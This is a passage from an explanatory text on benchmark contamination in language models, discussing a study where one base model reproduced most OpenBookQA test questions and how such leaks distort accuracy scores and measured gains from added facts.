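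### A model that writes out the test

A copy on a website doesn't prove that a particular model learned it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for more direct evidence in November 2026. They tested four public base models on 20 benchmarks, including OBQA but not CSQA or QASC. For OBQA, the test works like this:

1. Give the model five solved example questions, followed by one question from the test set.
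2. Let it answer, and then prevent it from stopping, so that it keeps writing.
3. Compare any further questions that it writes with the rest of the test set.
4. Count a question as leaked only if the model writes the full question, all four options and the right answer together.

The comparison ignores capitalization, spacing and the order of the options, but it doesn't accept a paraphrase. Questions that were already in the prompt don't count. The prompt contains no part of the question that the model has to produce, whereas earlier tests often gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the second, which a model can sometimes guess.

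Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 427 of OBQA's 500 test questions (85.4%). In one run, it answered a question about saving money for a vacation, then wrote test questions in their original order, including ones about fog, predators and the roots of an oak tree. Of the next 15 questions, 14 matched completely. Chance can't plausibly explain this, so the model must have trained on the test set or a copy of it.

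The other three models, from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi, reproduced no complete OBQA question. When Qin and colleagues required only the question text to match, Tencent's model reproduced four questions and Xiaomi's reproduced one.

The strict rule can still give false alarms on some benchmarks. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. The rule flagged between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande as leaked for each of the four models, but the researchers don't treat these matches as evidence of leakage. OBQA's questions don't come in such pairs.

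### Why 14.20% does not measure ability

Qin and colleagues also calculated an "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked question as wrong. On OBQA, this lowers ERNIE's score from 98.60% to 14.20%. The other three models keep their scores of 95.80%, 94.80% and 88.40%.

The 14.20% looks like the score of a model that does worse than guessing, but the arithmetic shows otherwise:

- ERNIE originally answered 493 of the 500 questions correctly.
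- The model reproduced 427 questions, which leaves 73 unmatched.
- An Anti-Hack score of 14.20% means 71 right answers, all of them among the 73 unmatched questions.

ERNIE was therefore right on about 97% of the questions that it did not reproduce. A perfect model with the same leaks could score no more than 14.6%, because only 73 questions can earn points. The Anti-Hack score therefore mostly measures how much of the test leaked. Using it to estimate ability means assuming that ERNIE would otherwise have failed every question it had memorized, which is very unlikely for a model of this kind.

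The 97% is also an imperfect measure. ERNIE reproduced the wording of 18 of the 73 unmatched questions but got an option or the answer wrong. It did not reproduce the text of the other 55 questions, yet it answered all of them correctly. It may have memorized some of these without writing them out, or it may just be good at elementary science. A model with DeepSeek's accuracy of 95.80% would get all 55 right about 9% of the time, so this result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

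The paper doesn't report the four models' scores on the 55 or 73 remaining questions, so it's impossible to tell how much the leaks raised ERNIE's 98.60%. Without the leaks, ERNIE might have scored around 95%, as two of the other models did, or much less.

Qin and colleagues point out that finding no match doesn't prove that a model's training data were free of test questions. A model may have learned that the hawk catches the gecko without being able to reproduce the question in its original format. Its training data may also include a paraphrase, or a copy of the test in a different order. DeepSeek's score on OBQA is therefore more credible than ERNIE's, but leaked answers may still have raised it.

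### How leaks affect a comparison with and without facts

Leaks can make the measured gain from added facts too small or too large, even though the same leaks affect the model's scores both with and without those facts.

They make it too small when the model already remembers the answers. Suppose that it remembers a share m of the test questions and gets them right either way. The facts can then help only on the others, so

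measured gain = (1 − m) × gain on the other questions

If m is 85.4%, facts that add five points on new questions raise the total score by only 0.7 points, or fewer than four questions out of 500. ERNIE starts at 98.60%, so it has only seven errors left to correct. Researchers who see such small gains could wrongly conclude that the facts were useless.

Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) write in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* that remembered answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, weaken "the measured effect of any reasoning method". Their leak test gives a model other problems from the same dataset before the one being tested. If these make the tested problem's text less probable to the model, the test counts it as memorized. It flagged 45.9% of MATH for Qwen3-4B, but also 14.9% for an older model whose training data predate MATH, so some of the flags are false alarms.

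Their own method averaged 0.19 accuracy on MATH, against 0.61 for ordinary training. Remembered answers could shrink a method's advantage, but they wouldn't by themselves explain such a large deficit. The general argument still holds for OBQA.

Leaked answers inflate the measured gain when only the knowledge-enhanced model can use them. A system that searches the web may find the test question and its answer. The unaided model cannot see that page, so the resulting advantage looks like a benefit of added knowledge. This is a realistic risk for OBQA, because one release of Common Crawl contained the text of 30.2% of the test questions.

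Added facts might also help a model recall a question it has seen. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, argue that partial clues can trigger such recall. In one condition of their experiment, one copy of a model passes a full question to a second copy, which answers it. In the other condition, several copies each delete part of the question, reword it and add irrelevant text before passing it on. The damaged versions should not lead to better answers than the full question, but for several models they did.

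Song and colleagues take this as a sign of contamination, but their experiment used only 100 questions from one public benchmark. Another explanation is also possible, because several rewordings give the answering model more than one way to understand a question, and the copies that write them may add useful hints. The result is some evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that the models remembered the questions.

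A model could answer OBQA's hawk question from recall. If it was trained on the Pile, its training data may have included a page with the question, the answer "gecko" and the core fact that hawks eat lizards. Giving the model that fact repeats part of the page. If the model then chooses "gecko", it may have reasoned that a gecko is a lizard, or the fact may have triggered recall of the answer.

The table compares these effects using invented numbers. In every row, the facts raise accuracy from 80% to 86% on questions that have not leaked.

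| Situation | Without facts | With facts | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 80.0% | 86.0% | 6.0 points |
| The model remembers 40% of the questions | 88.0% | 91.6% | 3.6 points |
| The search finds the answers to 10% of the questions | 80.0% | 87.4% | 7.4 points |
| The facts remind the model of 40% of the questions | 80.0% | 91.6% | 11.6 points |

The facts are equally useful in all four cases, but the measured gain ranges from 3.6 to 11.6 points. The second and fourth rows have the same final score, so only the score without facts distinguishes them.

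Researchers can handle the third case by removing any retrieved text that contains a test question. The other two are harder to handle because the leak is inside the model. One approach is to change the questions so that a remembered answer is wrong. Senatorov and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by giving the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division new meanings in each problem. Replacing one of the two facts behind a QASC question would serve the same purpose.

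Researchers can also report the gain separately for questions that the model can't reproduce. This works only if the model hasn't memorized most of the test. There are only 73 OBQA questions that ERNIE can't reproduce, and it already answers all but two of them correctly, so added facts could correct at most two answers in this group.
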